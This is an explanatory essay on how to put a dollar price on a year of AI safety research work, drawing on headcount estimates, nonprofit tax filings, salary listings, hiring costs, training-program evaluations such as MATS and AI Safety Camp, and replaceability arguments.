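# Putting a dollar value on an AI safety researcher's time

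## What is being priced, and why neglectedness needs a price

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It runs on money and people's time, which are measured in different units. A foundation reports its grants in dollars, but a company that puts twenty of its own staff on safety may publish no budget for them, so an outsider can do little more than count the staff. Anyone who wants one figure for the whole field has to put a dollar value on a year of one person's work. Existing estimates range from about $100,000 to several million dollars, and the choice can change the total severalfold.

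### Neglectedness and marginal value

Most people who want such a total are comparing problems to decide where to give money or spend a career. They consider, among other things, a problem's neglectedness, or how few resources already go to it. The fewer there are, the more an extra unit should achieve. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a widely used version of this idea. It multiplies three factors: how much good solving the problem would do, how much of the problem a doubling of effort would solve, and how neglected the problem is. The unit of resources can be a dollar or a year of labor. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, a post on the same framework, puts "and/or" between money and people. That works as a definition, but adding up the resources of a field with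 plenty of both requires an exchange rate between them.

Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. People tend to take a problem's best opportunities first, so later money and later recruits go to somewhat less useful work. Someone deciding where to put a resource therefore needs to know its marginal value, the value of one more unit given what is already there. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically. If a field with total resources R achieves V = k ln R, for some constant k, then one more unit adds about k/R. Under this model, going from $50 million to $100 million buys as much progress as going from $100 million to $200 million, and the next dollar does half as much good in a $200 million field as in a $100 million field. Someone who overstates a field's resources by a factor of five therefore understates the marginal value of a contribution by the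 same factor.

The price put on staff time hardly matters for some comparisons. By 80,000 Hours' figures, about $300 billion a year goes to global health and under $100 million to fighting factory farming, and no plausible price would reverse that ranking. The gap between AI safety and another small field is much narrower, so the price of a person-year could determine which one counts as more neglected.

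*against neglectedness*, a post about the same framework, objects that the measure ignores how steeply returns fall and doesn't apply to problems where work yields little until all the parts are combined at the end. The second objection may well fit AI safety, since half of a method for controlling a powerful AI system might be worth very little. 80,000 Hours also grants that neglect is a good sign only where other people have bad reasons for staying away. These are reasons to put less weight on any total, but anyone who computes one still has to pick a price, and the objections don't help them choose it.

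### Who counts, and how many there are

Labor is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the number of hours one full-time person works in a year, so two half-time researchers make one FTE, and an engineer who spends one day a week on safety counts as 0.2.

Who should count as a safety researcher is less settled. On the technical side, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists interpretability (working out how a model reaches its decisions), evaluations (testing what a model can do and tends to do), scalable oversight (supervising systems whose output humans can no longer check directly) and ways of monitoring and confining models. The governance side includes safety standards, audits, liability law and control over access to computing hardware. The argument about prices mostly concerns technical researchers, because AI companies bid the most for them.

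*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that there were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs as of September 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese listed every organization that turned up, including 67 active technical and 49 active non-technical ones, and made what McAleese calls an intuitive guess at each one's FTEs from its team page, LinkedIn presence and research output. The largest technical entries were the UK AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs, Anthropic with 40, and the evaluation nonprofit METR with 31. A reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, at 10 FTEs and at 40, and the corrected table lists it once, at 30.

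Several readers thought the total was too low. One said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed in the table, and another was surprised at how few researchers the table listed for Anthropic. McAleese replied that the count covered teams working full time on safety, and that including staff who sometimes work on it could raise the total considerably. A third reader noted that the estimates for past years had all risen since the 2022 version, and inferred that the true current number might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the estimate. That would put the technical total at 900 to 1,200 people.

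This last inference is weaker than it looks, because part of the revision came from a change of method. The 2022 version assumed that each organization started with one person and grew steadily. The 2025 version instead gives each organization its present size in every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the counts for early years but doesn't affect the current one. The rest of the revision came from adding organizations that the first count had left out, which is a fair reason to expect more omissions.

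Nobody seems to have repeated the organization-by-organization count in 2026. If McAleese's growth rates (21 percent a year for technical FTEs, roughly 30 percent for the others) held for one more year, the same method would have given nearly 1,400 FTEs in September 2026, about 730 of them technical and 650 non-technical. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* estimates that "a few thousand people" are focused on the most important risks from advanced AI, because McAleese's count includes only organizations that brand themselves as AI safety. The article gives no breakdown of its estimate. For comparison, it adds that the Nature Conservancy alone employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

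Olson (2026) gives an even rougher estimate for the AI companies, suggesting in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that their safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people at most. Olson meant this as an alarmingly small number, but a full flight would hold at least twice the roughly 110 people that McAleese's tables show at these companies.

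The field in late 2026 probably has somewhere between 1,400 and a few thousand FTEs, and most of that range comes from differences in who is counted. 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort by people consciously working on the problem, and allows for everyone else when judging how solvable the problem is. How neglected a problem looks also depends on how narrowly it is defined. AI control, for example, is the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. McAleese's list has only two organizations in that category, Redwood Research with 10 FTEs and Luthien with 1. AI control therefore looks about fifty times more neglected than technical AI safety as a whole, even though it is part of technical AI safety. 80,000 Hours warns about this effect, and the only remedy is to use the same boundary when counting the money, the people and the benefits.

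### What the price does to the total

A nonprofit researcher's salary usually comes out of a grant, so counting both the grant and the researcher would count her twice. To avoid this, the total should add only people whose pay isn't included in any grant figure. Besides the roughly 110 FTEs at AI companies, McAleese's tables list about 135 at government bodies: 75 at the UK AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That makes about 250, not counting university staff on ordinary academic salaries. To illustrate the arithmetic, this section assumes that grants to the field total $100 million a year.

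| Price of one FTE for a year | Value of 250 FTEs | Total with grants | Share due to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $25 million | $125 million | 20% |
| $1.2 million | $300 million | $400 million | 75% |
| $3 million | $750 million | $850 million | 88% |

If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar looks nearly seven times as valuable based on the first row as it does based on the last, even though both rows describe the same field.

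80,000 Hours avoids adding money and staff together by scoring them separately and keeping whichever is larger. Comparing them still requires an exchange rate, and the scoring table implies one of $100,000 a year per person, since it matches $1 million a year with 10 full-time staff and $100 million with 1,000.

### One researcher, several prices

The differences are easier to see on one person. Take an invented technical researcher, whose figures are illustrative. A nonprofit pays her $150,000 a year, and an AI company has offered her $1.2 million a year. There are at least four ways to price a year of her work:

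- Her full employment cost is her salary plus payroll taxes, benefits, office, management, computing and other spending that the nonprofit needs to employ her for a year, probably a few hundred thousand dollars in all.
- Her replacement cost is what it would take to find, select and train another person who could do the same work, perhaps tens of thousands of dollars for a junior role and a good deal more for a senior one, paid once and not every year.
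- Her opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative she gives up, here a salary of $1.2 million, which is $1.05 million a year more than she earns now.
- Her stated exchange rate is the sum of donations that a respondent, such as the head of an organization or a grantmaker, says would be as good as having her, and such answers have run from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million, sometimes for three years of work.

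### Three questions behind one number

Part of the spread is real disagreement about how useful safety research is. Another part comes from people answering different questions.

A funder drawing up a budget wants to know what the work costs. For the invented researcher, that is her full employment cost, plus some replacement cost if the nonprofit has yet to recruit anyone. The company's offer doesn't affect that cost as long as she is willing to stay for $150,000. If she starts to consider leaving, the nonprofit may have to raise her pay in response to the offer.

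The value of a researcher's work is separate from its cost. For a funder, the value is the amount of other spending that would do as much good, and it can be far higher than the cost. A hire's surplus is her value to the organization minus what she costs. If organizations could easily turn money into researchers, those with cash in the bank would keep hiring until one more researcher was worth only what she cost, and the surplus on the next hire would shrink toward zero. So if leaders say that a hire costing $300,000 is worth $2 million, either something is blocking hiring or the leaders are wrong about the value.

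*How much technical talent is there?* (2026), a paper about whether IT consulting firms could supply more technical talent for AI safety, offers some support for the first explanation. Its introduction argues that access to this talent is the bottleneck, and that few organizations outside the leading AI companies and some academic groups can do difficult alignment and evaluation work quickly. MATS, a training program for new safety researchers, has supported only several hundred people since 2021. If talent is the bottleneck, a grantmaker with an extra $300,000 can't count on getting another researcher for it, at least not soon, and the cost of current researchers is a poor guide to what one more would be worth.

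The researcher herself can't choose a career from either number alone. She has to compare the good her research does with the good she could do from the company, partly by donating and partly through the job itself, which might help safety or harm it. She also has to consider replaceability, meaning how much of the work someone else would do if she left. Suppose her research is worth $1 million a year in donations, and she could give away $500,000 a year at the company. Leaving aside the job's own effects, she should stay. Now suppose, with everything else unchanged, that the nonprofit could fill her post with someone who would do 70 percent as much good and would otherwise be working outside the field. If she left, the field would lose research worth $300,000 a year and gain $500,000 in donations, so, still leaving aside the job's own effects, she should go.

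There are reasons to use either cost or worth in a neglectedness estimate. The estimate measures what has gone into a field, which suggests using cost. But returns diminish because people have already done the most useful work, and how much of it they have done depends on what they contribute, regardless of their pay. That suggests using worth. Cost is much easier to observe, and can be found in an employer's budget.

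## What an employer pays for a researcher-year

The most direct measure of what a year of research is worth in dollars is the full cost of employing the researcher. An outsider can estimate this by adding the employer's other costs to the gross salary, or by using the employer's published accounts.

### From salary to full cost

The usual rule of thumb is that payroll taxes and benefits add 30 percent to a salary. US statistics support this, but they are easy to misread. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), benefits, including payroll taxes, made up 30.0 percent of private employers' total compensation costs in June 2026, which is equivalent to adding 43 percent to wages. For full-time staff, benefits added 46 percent, or $17.03 on top of $36.97 in wages per hour worked. But the bureau's benefits figure includes $4.40 of paid leave,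 which a researcher's salary already covers. Counting that leave as salary gives ($17.03 − $4.40) / ($36.97 + $4.40), or about 31 percent.

Payroll taxes and benefits add proportionally less to higher salaries, because US employers stop paying Social Security tax on earnings above a yearly ceiling and health insurance costs about the same for a junior administrator as for a senior researcher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, paid $4.31 million in salaries in 2024. Payroll taxes and benefits added $589,000, or 14 percent, according to its audited *Financial Statements* (2025).

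The same accounts show what comes after taxes and benefits. MIRI spent $6.48 million in all, or 1.5 times its salaries. That ratio understates the cost of a researcher, because the salaries it divides by include those of managers and fundraisers, who are part of the overhead when the question is what one researcher costs. Dividing by the $3.71 million that went to research and outreach staff gives 1.75. Scaled to a salary of $150,000, MIRI's spending looks like this:

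| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Gross salary | $150,000 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | $23,800 |
| Salaries of managers and fundraisers | $24,100 |
| Rent and office expenses | $23,700 |
| Contractors | $29,900 |
| Grants to others, travel, conferences, insurance and the rest | $10,500 |
| Full employment cost | $262,000 |

A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists 28 people employed at some point in 2024, which works out to an average cost of about $232,000 each. A full-time year would cost more if some of them worked for only part of 2024.

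### The multiplier of two

Few people who estimate the field's resources go through accounts line by line. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, uses a rule of thumb that an employee costs about twice her gross salary. Its author, McAleese, who also made the 2025 headcount of the field, started from the 30 percent rule, noted that offices, travel, events and computing come on top, and then used tax returns to find the total. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, the AI control nonprofit, and McAleese based the rule of thumb on these two figures.

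Two organizations are weak evidence for a general rule, especially when one ratio is twice the other. Judging by later filings, the MIRI figure looks reliable and the Redwood figure much less so. For 2021 to 2024, the tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* give ratios of 1.7, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.5, while ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* gives 3.5, 2.5, 3.8 and 3.9.

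Part of Redwood's high ratio comes from spending that had little to do with its own researchers. Redwood also recruited staff to run Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, and its 2022 payroll included a head of Constellation operations paid $234,234. But Constellation can't explain all of the ratio. By 2024 Redwood's spending had fallen from over $12 million a year to $2.9 million and nobody on its list of key staff had a Constellation title, yet the ratio was still 3.9. Its wage bill that year was only $742,000, so every additional $742,000 spent on anything else raised the ratio by one. Hiring contractors also raises the ratio, because their fees count toward total expenses but not wages. A group that hires researchers on contract therefore seems to have heavy overhead when it really has more researchers.

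METR, the evaluation nonprofit, is a useful third case because it experiments on AI models and is larger than Redwood. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows 2024 expenses of $8.23 million, 2.0 times the $4.08 million spent on wages. McAleese's rule is therefore fairly accurate for a mid-sized technical nonprofit, though mostly by luck, given what the rule was based on.

### Why computing makes the multiplier unstable

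Most overhead grows roughly in line with the number of staff, since each new person needs a desk, some of a manager's time and a place on the insurance plan. Computing costs depend more on what the person is studying. MIRI's accounts don't even list them separately, but a researcher who trains large models can easily use computing that costs more than her salary.

In an invented example, three researchers each earn $150,000 and cost their employer $262,000, excluding computing. The first does theory and uses $5,000 of computing a year, the second runs experiments on existing models and uses $50,000, and the third trains models and uses $1 million. Their total costs are 1.8, 2.1 and 8.4 times salary. No single multiplier fits all three, and one taken from a theory group would miss most of the third researcher's cost.

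Often the employer also gets no separate bill for computing. The UK's AI Security Institute promises staff "ample compute" on its *Careers* page, and a safety team at an AI company can run experiments on machines the company bought for other purposes. McAleese called the estimate for companies probably conservative, because a company like OpenAI likely spends much more on computing than Redwood does. It seems better to leave computing out of the multiplier and add its cost in dollars where it is known.

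### The $32 million estimate for AI companies

McAleese used the multiplier to estimate what AI companies spend on safety, by asking what it would cost to fund their safety teams as nonprofits like MIRI or Redwood. For each company, McAleese guessed the number of people on the team and their median salary, roughly doubled the salary, and multiplied by the number of people.

| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Total per year |
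|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

The total was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. McAleese built the model in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that draws a random value from each range and adds them up. The four companies rarely all come out low in the same draw, so the bottom of the overall range is well above the sum of their lowest totals. For comparison, McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy, then probably the field's largest funder, made about $46 million in safety grants in 2023.

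McAleese's table has a small arithmetic error. Twice $360,000 is $720,000, so Anthropic's cost per person should be higher than the table shows. At the midpoint of each team-size range, correcting this would add $3 million to the published estimate of $32 million. A larger ambiguity is that McAleese set out to price the teams as if they were nonprofits but used the salaries that companies paid. The midpoints add up to 60 people, who would cost $18 million at twice the invented researcher's nonprofit salary of $150,000. Both costs are reasonable to estimate, but $32 million is closer to what the companies were spending than to what a nonprofit would have needed.

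The inputs are also out of date. The table was made when Anthropic had 164 employees, and in 2025 McAleese counted about 110 safety staff at AI companies. At the old average of roughly $530,000 a person, they would cost $59 million a year. If all 110 earned the $1.2 million that an AI company has offered the invented researcher, their pay alone would be $132 million, and the multiplier would double that to $264 million. Doubling makes little sense at this level, because her office space, insurance and management wouldn't cost the company another $1.2 million.

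### What researchers earn in 2026

Salaries at some nonprofits have risen sharply in two years. In 2024 METR advertised $158,000 to $365,000 for a research scientist. In March 2026 it offered researchers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 and was open to paying much more for exceptional people. By August the range in its job listing *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* was $286,000 to $503,000. None of the staff named in METR's 2024 filing earned as much as $286,000 that year, even counting what some received from a related organization.

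Transluce, a nonprofit lab in San Francisco that builds tools for understanding AI systems, also offers high salaries. Its 2026 advertisement, *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*, gives a range of $250,000 to $500,000 plus benefits. Redwood paid its chief scientist $314,922 in 2024. Salaries are probably this high because these organizations compete with AI companies for staff, since METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with the top labs. The page also lists a retirement contribution of up to 8 percent of salary, several kinds of insurance, and catered lunch and dinner, all of which add to the cost of employing a researcher.

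Government pay is much lower. The AI Security Institute's advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, lists a range of £65,000 to £145,000 across five levels and an expected hiring salary of £85,000 to £95,000. Almost half of that salary is a "technical allowance", which the institute pays as ordinary salary but excludes when calculating its 28.97 percent pension contribution. On a salary of £90,000, the pension therefore costs about £12,800, or 14 percent. National Insurance, the British payroll tax, adds roughly another £12,750, bringing the total to 28 percent on top of salary, close to the American rule of thumb. The top salary was also £145,000 in a 2025 advertisement copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, and the institute has since only moved some of the allowance into base pay.

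Academic-style posts pay even less. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a two-year post. This was a security job, not an AI safety one, so it is only a rough guide to what a university would pay a safety researcher. In the United States, doctoral students cost less still. By McAleese's figures, the National Science Foundation's graduate fellowships cost about $98 million for some 2,000 students across the sciences, or $49,000 each. In Britain, McAleese describes a £117 million program meant to put at least 500 students through four-year doctorates in AI. That is at most £58,500 per student per year, close to what a junior researcher at the AI Security Institute earns.

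Doubling each salary gives a rough full employment cost. The British figures assume $1.30 to the pound.

| Post | Salary | Twice the salary, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute, research post | £45,505–£51,465 | $118,000–$134,000 |
| AI Security Institute, expected level | £85,000–£95,000 | $221,000–$247,000 |
| Invented researcher | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Transluce, scientist or engineer | $250,000–$500,000 | $500,000–$1 million |
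| METR, evaluation staff | $286,000–$503,000 | $572,000–$1 million |

The invented researcher therefore costs her nonprofit about $300,000 a year. She would cost $262,000 with MIRI's cost structure and $590,000 with Redwood's 2024 ratio. Her salary is close to the average at MIRI in 2024 but well below what METR or Transluce now offers. The top two figures in the table are probably too high, because rent and insurance don't double when pay does. If non-salary costs stayed at $150,000 per person, METR's range would be about $436,000 to $653,000. Even so, employers' costs run from a little over $100,000 to well over half a million dollars, without counting the value of the research. The $100,000 per person implied by 80,000 Hours' scoring table is at the bottom of this range.

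### What the cost leaves out

An employer's accounts record only paid work. Redwood's filings list several directors at $0, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, so any time they gave as directors is valued at nothing. Low pay causes a similar problem. McAleese reports that the median AI safety grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which often supports individuals doing independent research or retraining, was $25,000. If someone lives on that and savings for a year, that year is valued at a small fraction of a METR engineer's, even if the two do equally useful work.

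Cost is also a poor measure of a researcher's quality. MIRI paid Nate Soares $70,000 as executive director in 2017 and $236,614 as president in 2024. US consumer prices rose by less than 30 percent in that time, so his pay more than doubled in real terms. He may well have become better at the job, but the raise is poor evidence of how much better. Pay scales also understate the differences between researchers. The AI Security Institute's highest salary is only 2.2 times its lowest, but its best researcher is probably more than 2.2 times as productive as its newest.

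Scarcity is harder to see in the accounts, because they show what current staff cost, not what one more would cost. Suppose a nonprofit pays ten researchers $150,000 each and must offer $200,000 to attract an eleventh. If it then has to raise the other ten to $200,000 to keep them, the eleventh adds $700,000 a year to the wage bill, though the accounts will show only eleven salaries of $200,000. If nobody suitable applies, the vacancy adds no salary cost, so spending on researchers can look low even when there is a severe shortage of them.

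Rising pay causes the opposite error. If every nonprofit doubled its salaries and kept the same staff doing the same work, an estimate based on employment cost would show far more resources going into AI safety, and the field would look less neglected.

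## What it costs to find or train another researcher

Replacement cost can mean the cost of refilling one post or the cost of adding one researcher to the field. The two differ when a nonprofit that has lost a researcher hires a replacement from another safety group. This fills the nonprofit's post but leaves the other group with a vacancy, so the field is still one researcher short.

### Refilling one post

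An employer pays for advertising and outreach, for the hours its staff spend choosing someone, and sometimes for a trial period. For some months, a new researcher gets less done than an experienced one. Some hires don't work out, and the employer has to start again.

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now known as Coefficient Giving, published an unusually detailed account of its 2018 hiring round for research analysts. The analysts weren't AI safety researchers, but their work was similarly open-ended. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes a résumé screen, three paid work tests, an interview and a three-month in-person trial. Twelve people did the trial, with a salary, health insurance, help with housing and a promise of three months' severance if they didn't get an offer. Open Philanthropy hired four of them, plus one applicant who skipped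 the trial because of very strong work tests. *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, also from Open Philanthropy, calls the round a full-year effort.

Neither document gives a total cost, but the trials alone must have been expensive. Twelve people for three months is 36 months of pay, and severance for the eight who weren't hired would add 24. That makes 60 months of pay for five hires, or a year's salary per hire, not counting staff time. Open Philanthropy did get some value for this money, since the trial participants worked on real questions and four of them stayed.

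A shorter trial might not have worked. Muehlhauser reports that in most cases it took about two months to tell whether someone was a good fit, partly because much of the work was new to Open Philanthropy and it had no finished examples to show people. More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share Open Philanthropy's aims, but it lacked the ability to assess and train them. Karnofsky (2018), in *Hi, I'm Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy*, wrote that the hiring was meant more to build a strong team for several years later than to improve grants in the next couple of years.

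A rough budget for the invented researcher on $150,000 might look like this. Every figure is an assumption, with staff time priced at her full employment cost of $300,000 for a 2,000-hour year.

| Item | Without a trial | With a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising and outreach | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 200 hours of staff time | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Work tests, 20 candidates at $300 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
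| Three months' pay and three months' severance for one unsuccessful candidate | – | $75,000 |
| Half the normal output for six months | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Starting again when one hire in five fails | $29,000 | – |
| Total | $145,000 | $191,000 |

The second column assumes that the trial catches every bad hire, which is generous. If the new researcher stays four years, refilling the post adds $36,000 to $48,000 a year, or 12 to 16 percent, to her full employment cost. This is only an addition to the price of a researcher-year and can't be used as the price itself.

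The budget is also only enough if someone has time to train her. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety organizations don't have enough senior researchers to supervise junior ones. A nonprofit that loses a senior researcher therefore loses some of its ability to train her successor. The same interviews suggest that AI systems aren't yet a cheap substitute for junior staff, because automation is raising the standard for what a human has to contribute.

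### Adding a researcher to the field

Training programs are the obvious way to add researchers. The cost per added researcher is the cost per participant divided by the share of participants who become researchers because of the program. The cost per participant is fairly easy to find, but that share is very hard to estimate.

Ryan Kidd, fundraising for the 2026 programs at MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. In summer 2026, MATS offered fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing for 12 weeks, which together make up two thirds of that sum. It also provided housing, meals, travel and a research manager. For the autumn program, MATS raised the computing budget to $8,000 a month. At that rate, three months of stipend and computing come to $39,000 before housing and the other expenses, so $40,800 is probably too low by now.

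The average fellow seems to cost more than an additional one. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists a two-year grant of $23.6 million from Open Philanthropy in May 2025. With 200 fellows a year, that is $59,000 each, though the site marks the entry as having failed its source check. The mentors are volunteers, so neither figure includes their time. If a mentor spends five hours a week on a fellow for 12 weeks, those 60 hours are worth $9,000 at the invented researcher's full employment cost and $36,000 at the salary the AI company has offered her.

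According to Kidd, 80 percent of the alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. Dividing $40,800 by 0.8 gives $51,000 per added researcher, but only if none of them would have entered the field without MATS, which is very unlikely. In a 2024 survey by MATS, which 46 percent of its early alumni answered, 30 percent said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen would often have found another way into the field. The survey also found that 78 percent thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the program, but that figure includes people who answered only "possibly", and it doesn't show that they wouldn't have become researchers anyway.

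When MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025, they most often credited the program with improving their skills (32 people) and strengthening their résumés (30). Better skills plausibly add to the field's output. A stronger résumé helps someone get a job, but it adds nobody to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired another safety researcher.

There is a better estimate of the missing share for AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into short research projects with a mentor. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, looked up 101 participants from three of the camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI beforehand and had published something since, not counting their camp project. Removing those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left 8 whose careers the camp had plausibly changed, or 7.9 percent of the 101.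 Holton and Yagudin settled on a range of 5 to 10 percent. With about 100 participants a year and a proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000, that gives $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000.

The organizers commissioned this assessment, and both directors of the firm that did it had attended the camp, but the report discusses its own weaknesses. Of the 24 people who answered its survey, 4 said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of the roughly 225 who didn't answer, the share would be 1.6 percent, and the cost per new researcher would be $37,500 to $187,500. Holton and Yagudin also note that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, some of whom would have become researchers anyway.

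Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for MATS, so the best one can do is to try several shares.

| Share of fellows who become researchers because of MATS | Cost per added researcher |
|---|---|
| 80% | $51,000 |
| 40% | $102,000 |
| 10% | $408,000 |
| 5% | $816,000 |

The share at MATS could be higher or lower than at the camp. MATS gives people far more training, but it made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants in summer 2026, and people who get through that selection are the most likely to have succeeded without MATS. Kidd has written that many rejected applicants are very proficient and that some already have AI safety research experience.

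The size of the field suggests that the share is generally low across training programs. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. McAleese's growth rates imply that the field gained only about 280 FTEs in the year to September. Even if fellowships caused all of that growth, they would have added one researcher for every seven to nine fellows. This is a crude check, because McAleese's count is old and incomplete, and some new researchers replaced others who had left. MATS may also do much better than the average program, but the estimate would have to be far off for 80 percent to be plausible.

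Also, $40,800 is the cost of one more fellow, while the 80 percent is a figure for all past fellows. If MATS admits the best applicants first, an extra fellow is less likely than the average one to become a researcher. Commenters on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* argued about this, and one objected that nobody can rank applicants well enough to admit them in order of ability. That is probably true near the cutoff, but it doesn't make the extra fellow as good as the average one.

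Even a correct figure would only be the cost of finding or training someone who can do research. Holton and Yagudin distinguish programs that "push" people into the field by training them from jobs that "pull" them in by paying them. They compare spending about $40,000 to create a new researcher with spending about $80,000 to fund an existing one for a year. If a government or a company then employs the new researcher, the funder who paid for her training gets all her later work for free. But someone still pays her salary, so an estimate of the total resources the field uses has to include it.

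### Quality-adjusted research years

Counting new researchers treats a brilliant scientist and a struggling student as equals. The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, tried to correct for this in 2023 with the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool with misleading inputs). *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* computes the expected number per participant as

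QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) q(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 60 years.

Here, s is the weight for the type of job, and a is the person's ability relative to the average. Inside the integral, h is the share of each year spent on research, r the relevance of the topic, p productivity relative to the person's peak, d the discount for later work, and q the chance that the person is still working in AI. The model calculates this with and without the program, and the difference is the program's benefit.

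Its simplest example is a $200,000 program for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist, and those who do would work for 58 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. With no discounting, each student yields 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the program yields 11.6 QARYs at about $17,000 per QARY.

The full models cover real programs, including some for professionals in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). Their results are in QARYs per million dollars, but cost per QARY is easier to compare with a salary.

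| Program | Cost | QARYs | Cost per QARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9 million | 43 | $209,000 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |
| Workshop at a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | $310 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | $35 |
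| Funding a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
| Funding a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |

These numbers can't be used as the price of an FTE, as the scientist's row shows. The scientist works for one year, but the model assumes ten times the average ability and a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, so the year counts as 84 QARYs. That year costs $500,000, or about $6,000 per QARY.

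The $35 figure for the social event is hard to take seriously. It depends on the assumption that the event very slightly shifted what attendees went on to study, and on a rough guess at how many stayed for more than five minutes. The documents describe most of their inputs as guesses made after "a short moment of thought". The weights matter just as much, since a professor counts as ten scientists and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of a scientist.

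The timing of the research also has a large effect. In the models, research loses 20 percent of its value for each year it lies in the future, because early work is assumed to do more to shape a small, fast-growing subfield. Together with the adjustments for productivity and for people leaving AI, this discount cuts the yield of the undergraduate stipends from 18,000 QARYs per million dollars to 340. Someone who thinks the most useful safety work has to wait for more advanced AI would discount future research much less, or not at all.

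The same adjustments apply to AI Safety Camp. If each new researcher costs $30,000, the higher of its two middle estimates, and does ten years of research, the cost is $3,000 per research-year. With a 20 percent annual discount, ten years of work are worth about 4.5 years today, so the cost rises to $6,700. If half of the new researchers become engineers and the calculation ignores their small contribution, it is $13,000. If they also need three years before they start, it is $26,000.

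All of these figures leave out the salary. Employing the new researcher for those ten years at $300,000 a year brings the undiscounted cost of a research-year to $303,000, not $3,000. The student programs in the table also look less expensive than they should beside direct funding, because their costs exclude the salaries that former students will later need, while the two rows for direct funding include the researcher's pay. Training costs become important only when few participants join because of the program or when careers are short. At $408,000 per added researcher and four years of work, training adds $102,000 a year, about a third of the $300,000 spent on employing her.

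### Whether someone else would have done the work

So far, the replacement has been as good as the person who left. If that is realistic, the nonprofit loses little when the hypothetical researcher leaves, however valuable her research is, because it can get nearly the same research from someone else for the cost of a hiring round. This is the replaceability argument. Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, express it as a fraction: the difference a person really makes divided by the difference she seems to make. If a doctor's operations save 100 lives, and other doctors would have saved 90 of them, the fraction is 10 percent.

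One reply is that near-equal candidates are rare, even when hundreds of people apply. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) tests this with a spreadsheet that draws applicants at random and compares the best two. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between them shrinks as more people apply and levels off at about 0.3 standard deviations. If it follows a log-normal distribution, as income roughly does, the gap can grow, because a bigger pool is more likely to contain someone exceptional. The gap stays constant when the logarithm of productivity has a standard deviation of 0.4, so that someone one standard deviation above the median is about 1.5 times as productive as the median applicant. With more variation than that, the gap grows as more people apply, and the best candidate becomes harder to replace.

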